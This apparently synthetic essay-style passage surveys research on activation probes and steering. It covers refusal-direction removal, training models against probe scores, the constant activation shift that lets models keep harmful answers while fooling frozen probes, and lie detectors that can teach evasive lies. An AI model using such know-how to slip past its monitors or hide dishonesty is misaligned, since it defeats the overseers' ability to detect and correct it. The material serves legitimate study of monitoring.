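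Preventative steering, unlike measuring with a probe, changes the model's activations. The researcher adds the persona vector v during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait. If the training examples show the trait, the model can fit them by changing its weights so that its activations move along v. When the researcher supplies that movement, fitting the examples requires less change to the weights. After training, the researcher stops adding the vector.

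Suppose the starting model's projection on v is 1, and fitting the training data requires a projection of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's own projection from 1 to 5. If the researcher adds 4 along v throughout training, the model can fit the data while its own projection stays at 1. A probe that reads the steered activations during training gives 5, but 4 of that is the added vector, so the researcher has to take the readings with the steering off.

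### A reading along v after preventative steering

In the example, the final reading is 1, the same as before training. We would expect this if the model never acquired the trait, but also if it acquired the trait without moving along v. Preventative steering removes the pressure to move along v, so a low reading along v mostly confirms that the steering removed that pressure.

The reading could even end up too low. Suppose some of the training data needs a projection of only 1. With 4 added, the model may learn to produce −3 to cancel the excess. When the researcher removes the vector, the projection stays at −3, and the frozen probe seems to show that training made the model's character better than it was at the start. The model's behaviour may not have improved, though, because the later layers learned to work with activations that included the added vector.

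Chen and colleagues also use the vector v to screen training data, flagging examples whose activations differ from the starting model's along v. Removing those examples selects for data that leaves the reading unchanged. This interferes less than steering during training, but harmful examples that v misses will remain, and v may then also miss their effect on the model.

Preventative steering may still be a good way to limit a trait, but the evidence that it worked has to come from behaviour or from a probe that had no part in the training, because the steering direction helped shape the model it is supposed to measure. The same problem arises when a probe's score is part of the training objective, and it is worse there because training rewards the model for a low reading.

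### When steering is built into the weights

A study published in August 2026 shows how far behaviour and a steered direction can separate during later training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed a refusal direction permanently by editing the weights of five models, and then fine-tuned them. For a direction d of length 1, the edit is

W′ = W − c · d(d · W)

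where W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, d · W is the part of its output along d, and c sets how much of that part to remove. In the three Llama models c was 1, so these matrices could no longer write anything along d. In the other two it varied by layer.

The supervised fine-tuning used general instruction data in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The reinforcement learning used a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

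| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals and reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two kinds of training used different data, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning inherently undoes less of the edit. Glass and colleagues also shortened the models' answers by amplifying a direction for brevity. That effect mostly remained after training, perhaps because little in the training data worked against it.

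Surprisingly, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any run, even where most of the refusals had returned. The models must have regained their refusal behaviour mainly through other changes.

In the edited Llama models, a frozen probe with w = d would give nearly the same score to every prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused around half of the harmful requests, but their matrices had regained less than 2% of their original strength along d. The probe's scores would probably still have been almost constant, so their average would not have shown that refusal had returned. However, Glass and colleagues didn't run such a probe, and its AUROC could have recovered even if the scores stayed close together.

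They suggest that the original direction no longer controls refusal in the fine-tuned models, but they didn't test this. A simple test would be to remove the direction again at inference time and count refusals. Preventative steering needs a similar test, since a model prevented from learning a trait along one direction may learn it along another.

### Whether to test a probe causally before freezing it

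Researchers disagree about how much a probe needs a causal test. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that anyone who claims a model uses a direction has to show that the direction affects the model's outputs. A causal test is also useful in practice for a frozen probe, because training that changes the behaviour is more likely to move the probe's score if the behaviour depends on the direction. Without that dependence, the behaviour could change a great deal while the score stays flat.

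A probe can measure something accurately without controlling it. Galeone and colleagues' detector perfectly distinguished real entities from invented ones, but steering with it failed. Rejecting every probe that steers badly would therefore discard useful detectors. Choosing the probe that steers best would tend to select directions close to the difference of means, which were much worse classifiers in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

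A successful test can also mislead, because an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway other than the intended one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines such interventions. Some of its evidence comes from pathways that researchers planted, but it also reports candidate cases in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. Even a sound result may not last through training. Anthropic observed that the causal effects of individual features in one of its Claude models often changed during the later stages of training.

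Much of this disagreement goes away once researchers specify what they are claiming. Good tests of detection can support the claim that a probe detects dishonest text, but the claim that the model relies on the probe's direction when it generates such text also needs a causal test. The causal test is worth running in either case, provided that researchers use the result to limit their claims and not to choose among probes after the fact.

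In a steering test, the researcher first fixes the direction w, then measures how adding it and removing it affect behaviour. The test is safest on a separate copy of the starting model. Steering at inference time doesn't change the weights, but leftover steering code or an edited checkpoint could easily end up in the training run. The prompts should differ from those in the evaluation set, and the steered answers should stay out of the training data.

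Steering experiments need random directions as a control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know", abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had been getting wrong with low confidence. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 1 to 9 points, so some of the change would have happened with almost any vector.

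After fine-tuning, the researcher can repeat the steering test on a copy of the final model. If the direction affected behaviour before training but no longer does, an unchanged probe score offers little reassurance, even if the probe still classifies the old examples well.

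## What happens when a model is trained on the probe's score

Researchers who have a probe that detects dishonesty may want to make a model more honest by training it to get a lower score on the probe. Sometimes this works, but a low score no longer shows that it did, because training would lower the score whether or not the model became more honest. How much less accurate the probe becomes depends on how training uses its score.

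### Three ways to train on a score

The most direct way is to add the score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The score s = w · h + b depends on the activation h, which depends on the model's weights. Training can therefore calculate how a small change in each weight would change the score. For the activation itself, the answer is simple:

∂s/∂h = w

Each training step pushes activations along −w, the direction in which the score falls fastest, and can do so without changing the model's text. Training on the score this way puts more pressure on the probe than any other route does.

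In the second route, the score is part of the reward in reinforcement learning. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, the reward R depends on both the model's answer y and the weights, and the exact gradient of the average reward has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log p(y)] + E[∇R]

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to y, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The first part makes well-rewarded answers more likely, while the second changes the activations so that the same answer gets a higher reward. Standard policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, use only the first part. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* describes the remaining pressure on the probe as indirect, and credits the underlying proof to Taufeeque and colleagues.

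Training on a probe's score puts pressure on the model even when no gradient passes through the probe. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* points out that reinforcement learning exists to optimise things that have no usable gradient. If some dishonest answers score low because of their phrasing, training will favour that phrasing. The weight changes that make those answers more likely will also alter the activations, although no gradient from the probe directs how they change.

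Researchers can keep drift in the model's activations from affecting the reward by passing the new model's answers through a frozen copy of the starting model and applying the probe there. The reward then depends only on the text, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe wrongly scores as honest. *Drop the Act* uses the score as a filter instead. It fits a probe once on the base model to detect reasoning steps written after the model has already settled on an answer, and during GRPO it removes answers whose score exceeds a threshold.

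The third route uses the probe to label preferences. Given two answers to the same prompt, the probe determines which one counts as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, then minimises

−log σ(k[log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

where σ is the logistic function, k is a constant, y₊ and y₋ are the better and worse answers, and p₀ is the starting model's probability. The probe's score doesn't appear in this formula. It only decides which answer is y₊, so a narrow difference in score has the same effect as a wide one. If someone wrote both answers in advance, the model also can't search for new answers that fool the probe, though it can learn whatever mistakes the probe made in labelling the old ones.

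| Route | What training can change to improve the score |
|---|---|
| Score in the loss | Activations directly, as well as text |
| Reward, probe applied to the model in training | Text, with activations changing as a side effect |
| Reward, probe applied to a frozen starting model | Text only |
| Preference labels on prepared answers | How likely the model is to write one prepared answer over another |

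Preference labels can also train a separate reward model that then guides reinforcement learning, which brings back the search for new answers.

### Frozen and updated probes compared

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested the first route, using probes as the only signal for better behaviour. Its harmfulness experiments used two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed.

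The researchers fitted probes at layer 19 to 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with safety labels. They compared a single linear probe with a group of 16 nonlinear ones that flags a token if any member does. At each fine-tuning step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts. For a single probe, training then minimised

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, 1 + sₜ) + β KL(p₀‖p)

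The first term averages over the T tokens of the model's answers. A positive score means harmful, and a token stops contributing once its score falls to −1, so the loss pushes every token's score below the cutoff of 0 by a margin of 1. The second term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the new model gives the same next-token probabilities as the starting model and grows as the probabilities move apart. The researchers computed it on ordinary instruction-following answers, to protect the model's general abilities without tying it to its old answers to harmful requests. They set its weight β to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

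The researchers kept the probe frozen in some runs. In others, they continued fitting it after every step, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations, or discarded it and fitted a new one from scratch. The harmfulness runs lasted at most 50 steps.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score on 100 harmful prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe. StrongREJECT uses another model to grade how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores on 40 other prompts. For each run, the researchers used the checkpoint that was least harmful on the first 100 prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the starting model's performance on three benchmarks.

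| | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The gap between frozen probes and the others is large in all four columns. The differences between the last two rows are less consistent, and 40 prompts are too few to support firm conclusions about them. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same pattern, but its method is so similar that it adds little independent support.

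### The shift that defeats a frozen probe

The frozen probe failed because the scores of harmful and benign completions fell together, until most of the harmful ones were also below the cutoff. The loss makes this solution easy because it includes answers to both kinds of prompt, and its gradient points the same way for every token above the margin. Adding −cw to an activation lowers its score by c‖w‖² regardless of the text, so one constant shift can satisfy the loss for all tokens.

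In the earlier invented example, the harmful class has a mean score of +2, the other class has a mean of −2, and the standard deviation is 1. A shift of −6 moves the means to −4 and −8. About 99.9% of the harmful examples then score below the margin of −1, so the probe loss is nearly zero, but the AUROC is still 0.998. The KL term penalizes the shift only to the extent that the shift changes next-token probabilities on ordinary text. Shafran and Geva's finding that a model's output is insensitive to most directions suggests that this penalty can be small.

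A researcher could correct for the shift by subtracting each checkpoint's mean activation before applying the probe. This might make the cutoff usable again after a short run like these. It wouldn't make the probe independent again, because further training on the corrected score would favor other activation changes that improve the score and that the correction doesn't remove.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's Datalog models, the scores of both classes also shifted together. But nobody had trained those models on the probe, and their scores shifted as the models began to bluff. In the harmfulness runs, the scores shifted while the models kept giving harmful answers. So the scores of both classes can shift together with or without a change in behaviour. To tell which has happened, a researcher has to know whether the score influenced training and examine the model's answers.

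### What the updated probes changed

Refitting the probe during training removes the reward for shifting all activations by the same vector. The shift also moves the labelled texts' activations, so the next fit adjusts the probe's offset to compensate. To get a low score, the model's answers have to produce activations like those of the benign texts, and writing something harmless is one way to do that.

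However, the loss doesn't specify what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. When another model sorted the answers into categories, explicit refusals made up at most 1% at the selected checkpoints. Many answers redirected the request instead. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, such as a program with a placeholder where the harmful code should be, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

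Broken text was also common, especially with Mistral. One answer to a request for a fake-review strategy counted upwards from 1. Such answers get low StrongREJECT scores, which are good, because they are useless to anyone with harmful aims. The low scores in the table therefore overstate how well the models learned to handle these requests. The fitting data may be partly responsible, because a probe fitted only to harmful and benign completions is not trained to distinguish a sensible answer from a broken one.

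The improvement withstood attempts to remove refusal directions, but not further fine-tuning. When the researchers again tried to remove these directions from the continuously updated checkpoints, harmfulness changed by only −0.03 to +0.07, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.76 for the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct. But fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83 in the Llama trained against 16 updated probes, while the standard model stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small set of weights they had added. Whatever the explanation, the result is evidence against the idea that training on activations changes a model more deeply than training on its answers.

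The honesty experiment was more encouraging. The researchers fitted probes at layers 20 to 35 of Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, using instructed lies and honest answers from Liars' Bench. They then trained the model for up to 30 steps against continuously updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK. They measured honesty as the share of prompts on which the model's answer under pressure didn't contradict the belief it stated when asked plainly.

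| Trained against | MASK honesty |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| A group of nonlinear probes | 0.70 |
| A group of linear probes | 0.75 |

The answers stayed coherent and on topic. When asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the starting model produced one with made-up whistleblowers and a made-up declassified memo, while the trained model responded that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. Coherent answers like this are much better evidence of improved behaviour than a low harmfulness score that partly reflects broken text.

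The figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the most honest checkpoint using the same MASK results they report. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 0.07. The rise of 0.28 is probably too large to come from selection alone, but the rise of 0.16 is less certain. The honesty results also include no run with a frozen probe, so they don't show how much of the gain came from updating the probe.

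### Why an updated probe can't serve as the evaluator

The updated and refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during the harmfulness runs. After a rotation that large, the new score can be almost unrelated to the old one. Suppose w starts as (1, 0) and ends as (0, 1), with an offset of 0 throughout. The same activation, (3, −1), would score 3 at the start and −1 at the end. A graph of scores from a probe that changes during training would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in the probe.

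Each update also resets the cutoff, which hides any shift common to both classes. This keeps the training signal informative as the model drifts, but a fixed evaluator has to reveal that drift.

The researchers tested monitorability by fitting new linear probes to the trained models and taking the best layer. The table shows the probes' AUROC on 250 held-out examples of each class.

| | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
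|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 nonlinear updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Models trained against frozen probes gave similar results for harmfulness, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. So neither kind of training removed the information, and someone could build a new monitor afterwards. On three other kinds of data, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.06.

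These results, like any refit probe's accuracy, don't measure how harmful or honest a model has become. They are also weakest on MASK, where honesty improved and where they would be most useful. Fresh probes reached only 0.73 there before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it, so they detected lies under pressure poorly in both cases.

In another example, a harmless recipe for a "bomb", a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to alarming vocabulary, which a model has to represent to process text, whether or not the text is safe. A text-only baseline fitted to the same examples would help decide between these explanations.

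### Scores used as rewards

Fel and colleagues compared training with gradients through a probe to training without them. The experiments concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by illegitimate means. One test used chess puzzles, which were not part of the training. A file contained the best move, but the prompt forbade using it. In the reward-based runs, the probe's score reduced the reward by an amount that depended on the group of answers:

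λ_g = λ · min(1, σ_g/σ_ref)

Here λ_g is the strength of the penalty in that group, λ is 0.4, σ_g is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and σ_ref is a reference value. If every answer in a group earned the same reward, the penalty was zero. Without this adjustment, training on such a group would optimise only the probe's score.

To measure drift, Fel and colleagues passed the same saved answers through the models every ten updates and refitted the probe. By update 150, the refitted direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original when gradients had passed through the probe, and 0.65 to 0.75 in the other runs. Using the score as a reward kept the model closest to its starting point, whether the probe's input came from the model being trained or from a frozen reference model.

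These cosines correspond to rotations of about 58 degrees with gradients and 41 to 49 degrees without. If noise were equal in every direction, a frozen probe that started with a d′ of 4 would have an AUROC of 0.93 with gradients and 0.97 to 0.98 without. So leaving out the gradient probably helps a frozen probe but doesn't fully protect it. The cosine of the probe's direction also can't detect a common shift, which is what made the frozen probes fail in the harmfulness runs. The weight on the probe's score was 1 in the run with gradients and 0.4 in the others, so some of the difference in rotation may come from the larger weight.

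In a larger test of the frozen-copy approach, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used it in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answers and estimates whether each is false. The model maintains, retracts or corrects each claim the probes flag. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores. The researchers fitted these probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, and gave them an attention mechanism to weigh tokens differently.

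During training, the reward probes scored the frozen base model's activations on the new model's text, so the new model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. The reward multiplied the probe's score by two grades from the base model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. This penalized the kind of broken text that appeared in the harmfulness experiments.

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only ten percentage points of this come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing an answer, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections resolving false claims. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half of the 58% reduction didn't require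 training on the score.

Prasad and colleagues ran a test after training that is more relevant to frozen probes. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempted repairs, with activations from either the base model or the trained model. The success rates were essentially the same, so training had preserved the probes' ranking of repairs. But the comparison used a single seed, and because choosing the highest score depends only on order, it would not have detected a shift that changed all the scores equally.

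The researchers conclude that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, though they allow that this could change with more than 360 steps of optimisation. Their evidence is stronger because they measured hallucinations with Gemini rather than with the reward probes. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, so a consistent error in its judgements could have raised both the reward and the measured success. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand to guard against this.

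A probe can also be very accurate and still make a bad reward. In the student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but adding its score to the reward made performance collapse. A probe's accuracy is measured on answers the model wrote before reinforcement learning, and the model soon writes different ones during training.

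### Lie detectors as labellers

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies the third route, in which a lie detector helps label the answers used for preference learning. As the title suggests, the model may become honest or may learn lies that the detector misses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites this work as evidence that the outcome depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and regularisation, such as a KL penalty.

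Suppose an undetected lie gets a reward of 1, a detected lie gets −1 and an honest answer gets 0. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is 1 − 2t, so honesty is rewarded more than lying when t is above one half. If the detector catches 90% of plainly worded lies but only 30% of lies that contain a made-up citation, plain lies average −0.8 and lies with citations average 0.4, which is more than the reward for honesty.

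A detector that looks accurate on typical lies but misses invented citations would train the model to invent them. An algorithm that keeps sampling new answers is likely to find this weakness, whereas one that learns from prepared pairs can find it only if the pairs include such lies. A strong KL penalty discourages answers the starting model rarely gave. The detector's performance on the lies it catches least often therefore matters more than its average performance.

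Cundy and Gleave's detector had gaps of this kind. They examined how it scored different responses to one test question. The scores depended strongly on whether a response was true, but spurious cues also affected them, and a person could write a meaningful response by hand that fooled the detector. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that this analysis is subjective and covers only one example. Still, if a person can write such a response, a training run that samples thousands of answers may well produce one too.

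### The dispute over training on internals

The best-known case against training on a probe's score is Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a passage in which Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's output, the method the model uses to produce it, and the technique people use to analyse that method, and argues that developers should train only on the output. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

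Neel Nanda replied to this view in February 2026, after some people had criticised Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, for investing in such training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse choice than outputs. Internals might be better for some purposes, such as checking whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Nanda doesn't claim that developers should already use such training on their most advanced models.

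Nanda also argues that training tends to take the easiest path. If a task can be learned in a good way or a bad way, a probe that penalises the bad way only has to be harder to evade than the good way is to learn. The harmfulness experiments fit this argument. With a frozen probe, a constant shift was easier than giving up harmful answers, but with an updated probe the shift no longer worked.

Commenters on the post defended keeping interpretability as a test that is never used in training. One noted that developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have taught the model to hide it there. The same commenter expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved that it caused hiding, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong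 side.

Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that nonlinear probes or probes for other properties might still work after a linear one fails. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. His point about the tools is fair, but it doesn't address the commenter's worry that companies will adopt a method before anyone has checked for hiding. It also doesn't apply to the probe used in training, which Nanda himself expects training might break.

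The two sides' predictions differ most usefully on probes that are refitted during training. Nanda worries more about these than about frozen ones. He thinks researchers can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, but that repeated refitting pressures the model to stop representing the property in any way a probe can detect. In the comments, he predicted that probing would fail if this continued for long enough.

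The fresh-probe results support the first part of Nanda's view. They show little sign of the second, although some later layers became harder to read in the runs that refitted the probe from scratch. Runs of at most 50 steps on small models can't settle what would happen over thousands of steps. A much longer run would test his prediction if researchers fitted fresh probes along the way to data not used in training.

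## Keeping the probe out of training

A probe can influence training even if its score never enters the loss, the reward or the preference labels. Researchers may reuse its examples as training data, filter data with it, or use its readings to choose checkpoints and settings. These practices make a low score weaker evidence that the model has improved, and they are easy to miss because they don't look like training on the probe.

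### Indirect routes

The simplest leak is reused text. A team that has written pairs of honest and dishonest answers for a dishonesty probe may later add the honest halves to the fine-tuning data, since they are good examples of honest answers. Fine-tuning then makes those answers more likely, which can change the probe's scores on them even if the model is no more honest elsewhere. Reusing only the templates can have a similar but weaker effect. The overlap can also be accidental, for example if the same language model writes both the pairs and the fine-tuning data from similar instructions.

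Filtering the fine-tuning data with the probe is more damaging. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are dishonest, and the probe flags 600 of them with no false alarms. A model that reproduces the unfiltered data gives dishonest answers 10% of the time, and the probe flags 6% of its answers. Removing the flagged examples leaves 400 dishonest ones among 9,400, or 4.3%. If a model trained on the filtered data gives dishonest answers at that rate, and they resemble the remaining 400, the probe flags none of them. Its reading then falls from 6% to zero, although the rate of dishonest answers has fallen only from 10% to 4.3%.

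Researchers can also use the probe's score to choose among checkpoints, learning rates or data mixtures. Or they may change something and restart each time the score rises, until they get a lower one. Each change looks like ordinary debugging, but together they amount to a slow search for a run with a low score. This search is much weaker than training with gradients, because picking one of 20 runs conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the probe, while a gradient gives a value for every trainable weight at every step. It is still enough to produce a misleading result.

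### The best of twenty runs

Suppose a lab trains 20 independent runs that don't differ in their true dishonesty score, and each measured score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The run with the lowest score will look better than average by chance. For n runs and noise σ, the expected advantage is σmₙ, with

mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal.

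| Runs compared | mₙ | Expected advantage of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |

The best of 20 runs is expected to look 0.19 better than average, which is nearly twice the noise in a single score. Choosing among 20 successive checkpoints of one run usually causes less bias, because they are more alike than separate runs.

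Scoring the chosen run on texts that played no part in the choice removes this bias. The noise in the new score is unrelated to the noise in the original one, so the expected advantage drops to its true value of zero. A single new score still has a standard deviation of 0.1, and testing a claim about the training recipe, rather than one saved model, also requires new runs.

Fresh texts don't remove the probe's own errors. Suppose now that the runs do differ, and each score is the sum of three independent parts: the model's actual dishonesty, an error the probe makes on every text from that model, and noise from the choice of texts. If each part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17. On average, the best of 20 runs then looks 0.32 better than the mean, and each part contributes a third of that difference.

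| Measurement of the chosen run | Expected advantage |
|---|---|
| Same probe, original texts | 0.32 |
| Same probe, fresh texts | 0.22 |
| Second probe with unrelated errors, fresh texts | 0.11 |
| Actual dishonesty | 0.11 |

Even on fresh texts, the probe in this example shows twice the real improvement. If training optimises against the probe, this excess can grow until it accounts for nearly the whole reading. A constant shift like the one that defeated the frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also lowers the score on fresh texts.

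### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

Some researchers argue that rejecting finished models with a detector is much safer than training on the detector's score. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a numerical example. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals they intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers discard each model that fails and try another idea, the odds that the first model to pass is aligned are

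(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

or 50%. If they add a penalty for failing the test to the loss, the post's guess is that the figure stays near 10%, because training can turn a misaligned model that fails into a very similar one that passes. The guess depends on the assumption that the test is easy to get around.

Rejecting models that fail the test requires more training, since only 18% pass and the developers need between five and six full training runs on average. The test must also be good at separating aligned models from misaligned ones. According to the post, if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, passing raises the probability of alignment only to 2%.

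A commenter objects that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if only the third passes, it is about 1%. So a pass means little unless we know how many earlier attempts failed.

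Developers also usually choose what to try next based on earlier scores rather than at random, which makes rejection more like training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, and that the signals left out determine what developers can still measure. A held-back probe may therefore be less independent than it looks if training already rewards something similar to what the probe measures.

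### Choosing training data with a probe

Using a probe to choose data is reasonable if the researchers do it openly and measure the result some other way. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released the data and checkpoints from its later training. After preference training by DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It refused the same requests without the instruction, and the checkpoint before DPO refused them either way.

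To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the new behaviour. For each prompt, they took a harmful answer from the later checkpoint and a harmless one from the earlier checkpoint. They ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and computed the difference between their mean activations. They averaged these differences to get the probe's direction. They then computed the same difference for each of the 378,341 preference pairs in the training data (accepted answer minus rejected answer) and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity with the probe.

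In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a request that the rejected answer refused. Goodfire's post about the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describes one such pair, in which the accepted answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, then repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. They compared the probe's ranking with those of a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful, based on 100 answers to each of 120 prompts from real users.

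| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the data | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| At random | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradient-based method | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Probe | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Filtering with the probe cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the answers cut harmful answers by 78%. But swapping random pairs also produced a 35% cut, so the 78% can't be due entirely to the probe. Swapping also lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method had ranked the pairs.

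There is strong evidence that the probe found relevant data, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, both other methods did better than the probe. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67%, which suggests that retraining alone can move the result by a percentage point or more. For filtering, the probe beat the language-model judge by 0.75 points. Xiao and Aranguri's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

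GPT-5-mini scored the final answers without access to the probe. This matters because Xiao and Aranguri had removed the pairs that pushed the model along the probe's direction, so one would expect a low reading from the same probe whether or not the behaviour improved. However, GPT-5-mini had also screened the prompts used to build the probe, so a consistent mistake could have affected both steps. One person checked 500 of its labels and agreed with 90.6% of them. That is reassuring about large differences, but less so about exact rates near 2%, where missing even a small share of harmful answers would matter.

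### Probes that training never used

If a probe has influenced training, a second probe that hasn't may still give a useful reading. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this with Gemma-3-1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They used a version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely wrote anything toxic. They asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of online discussions, and labelled each response with a text classifier. They fitted logistic regression probes to the average activation over the response at layer 20, using a separate set of 500 examples for each probe.

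They used the probes in two kinds of training. For preference training, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and they labeled the response with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. For comparison, they ran preference training with labels from the text classifier. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on 10,000 comments and added the frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. Each method used either one probe or ten. With ten, they averaged the probes' scores for the preference labels and alternated between the probes during supervised training.

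Afterwards, they measured the AUROC of the training probes, two held-out probes fitted before training, and two probes refitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, classifier labels | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
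| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The starting model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23% of prompts. Preference training reduced this rate. Supervised training on toxic comments raised it to 38% without the probe penalty and 35% with it, a difference smaller than one standard error with only 100 test prompts.

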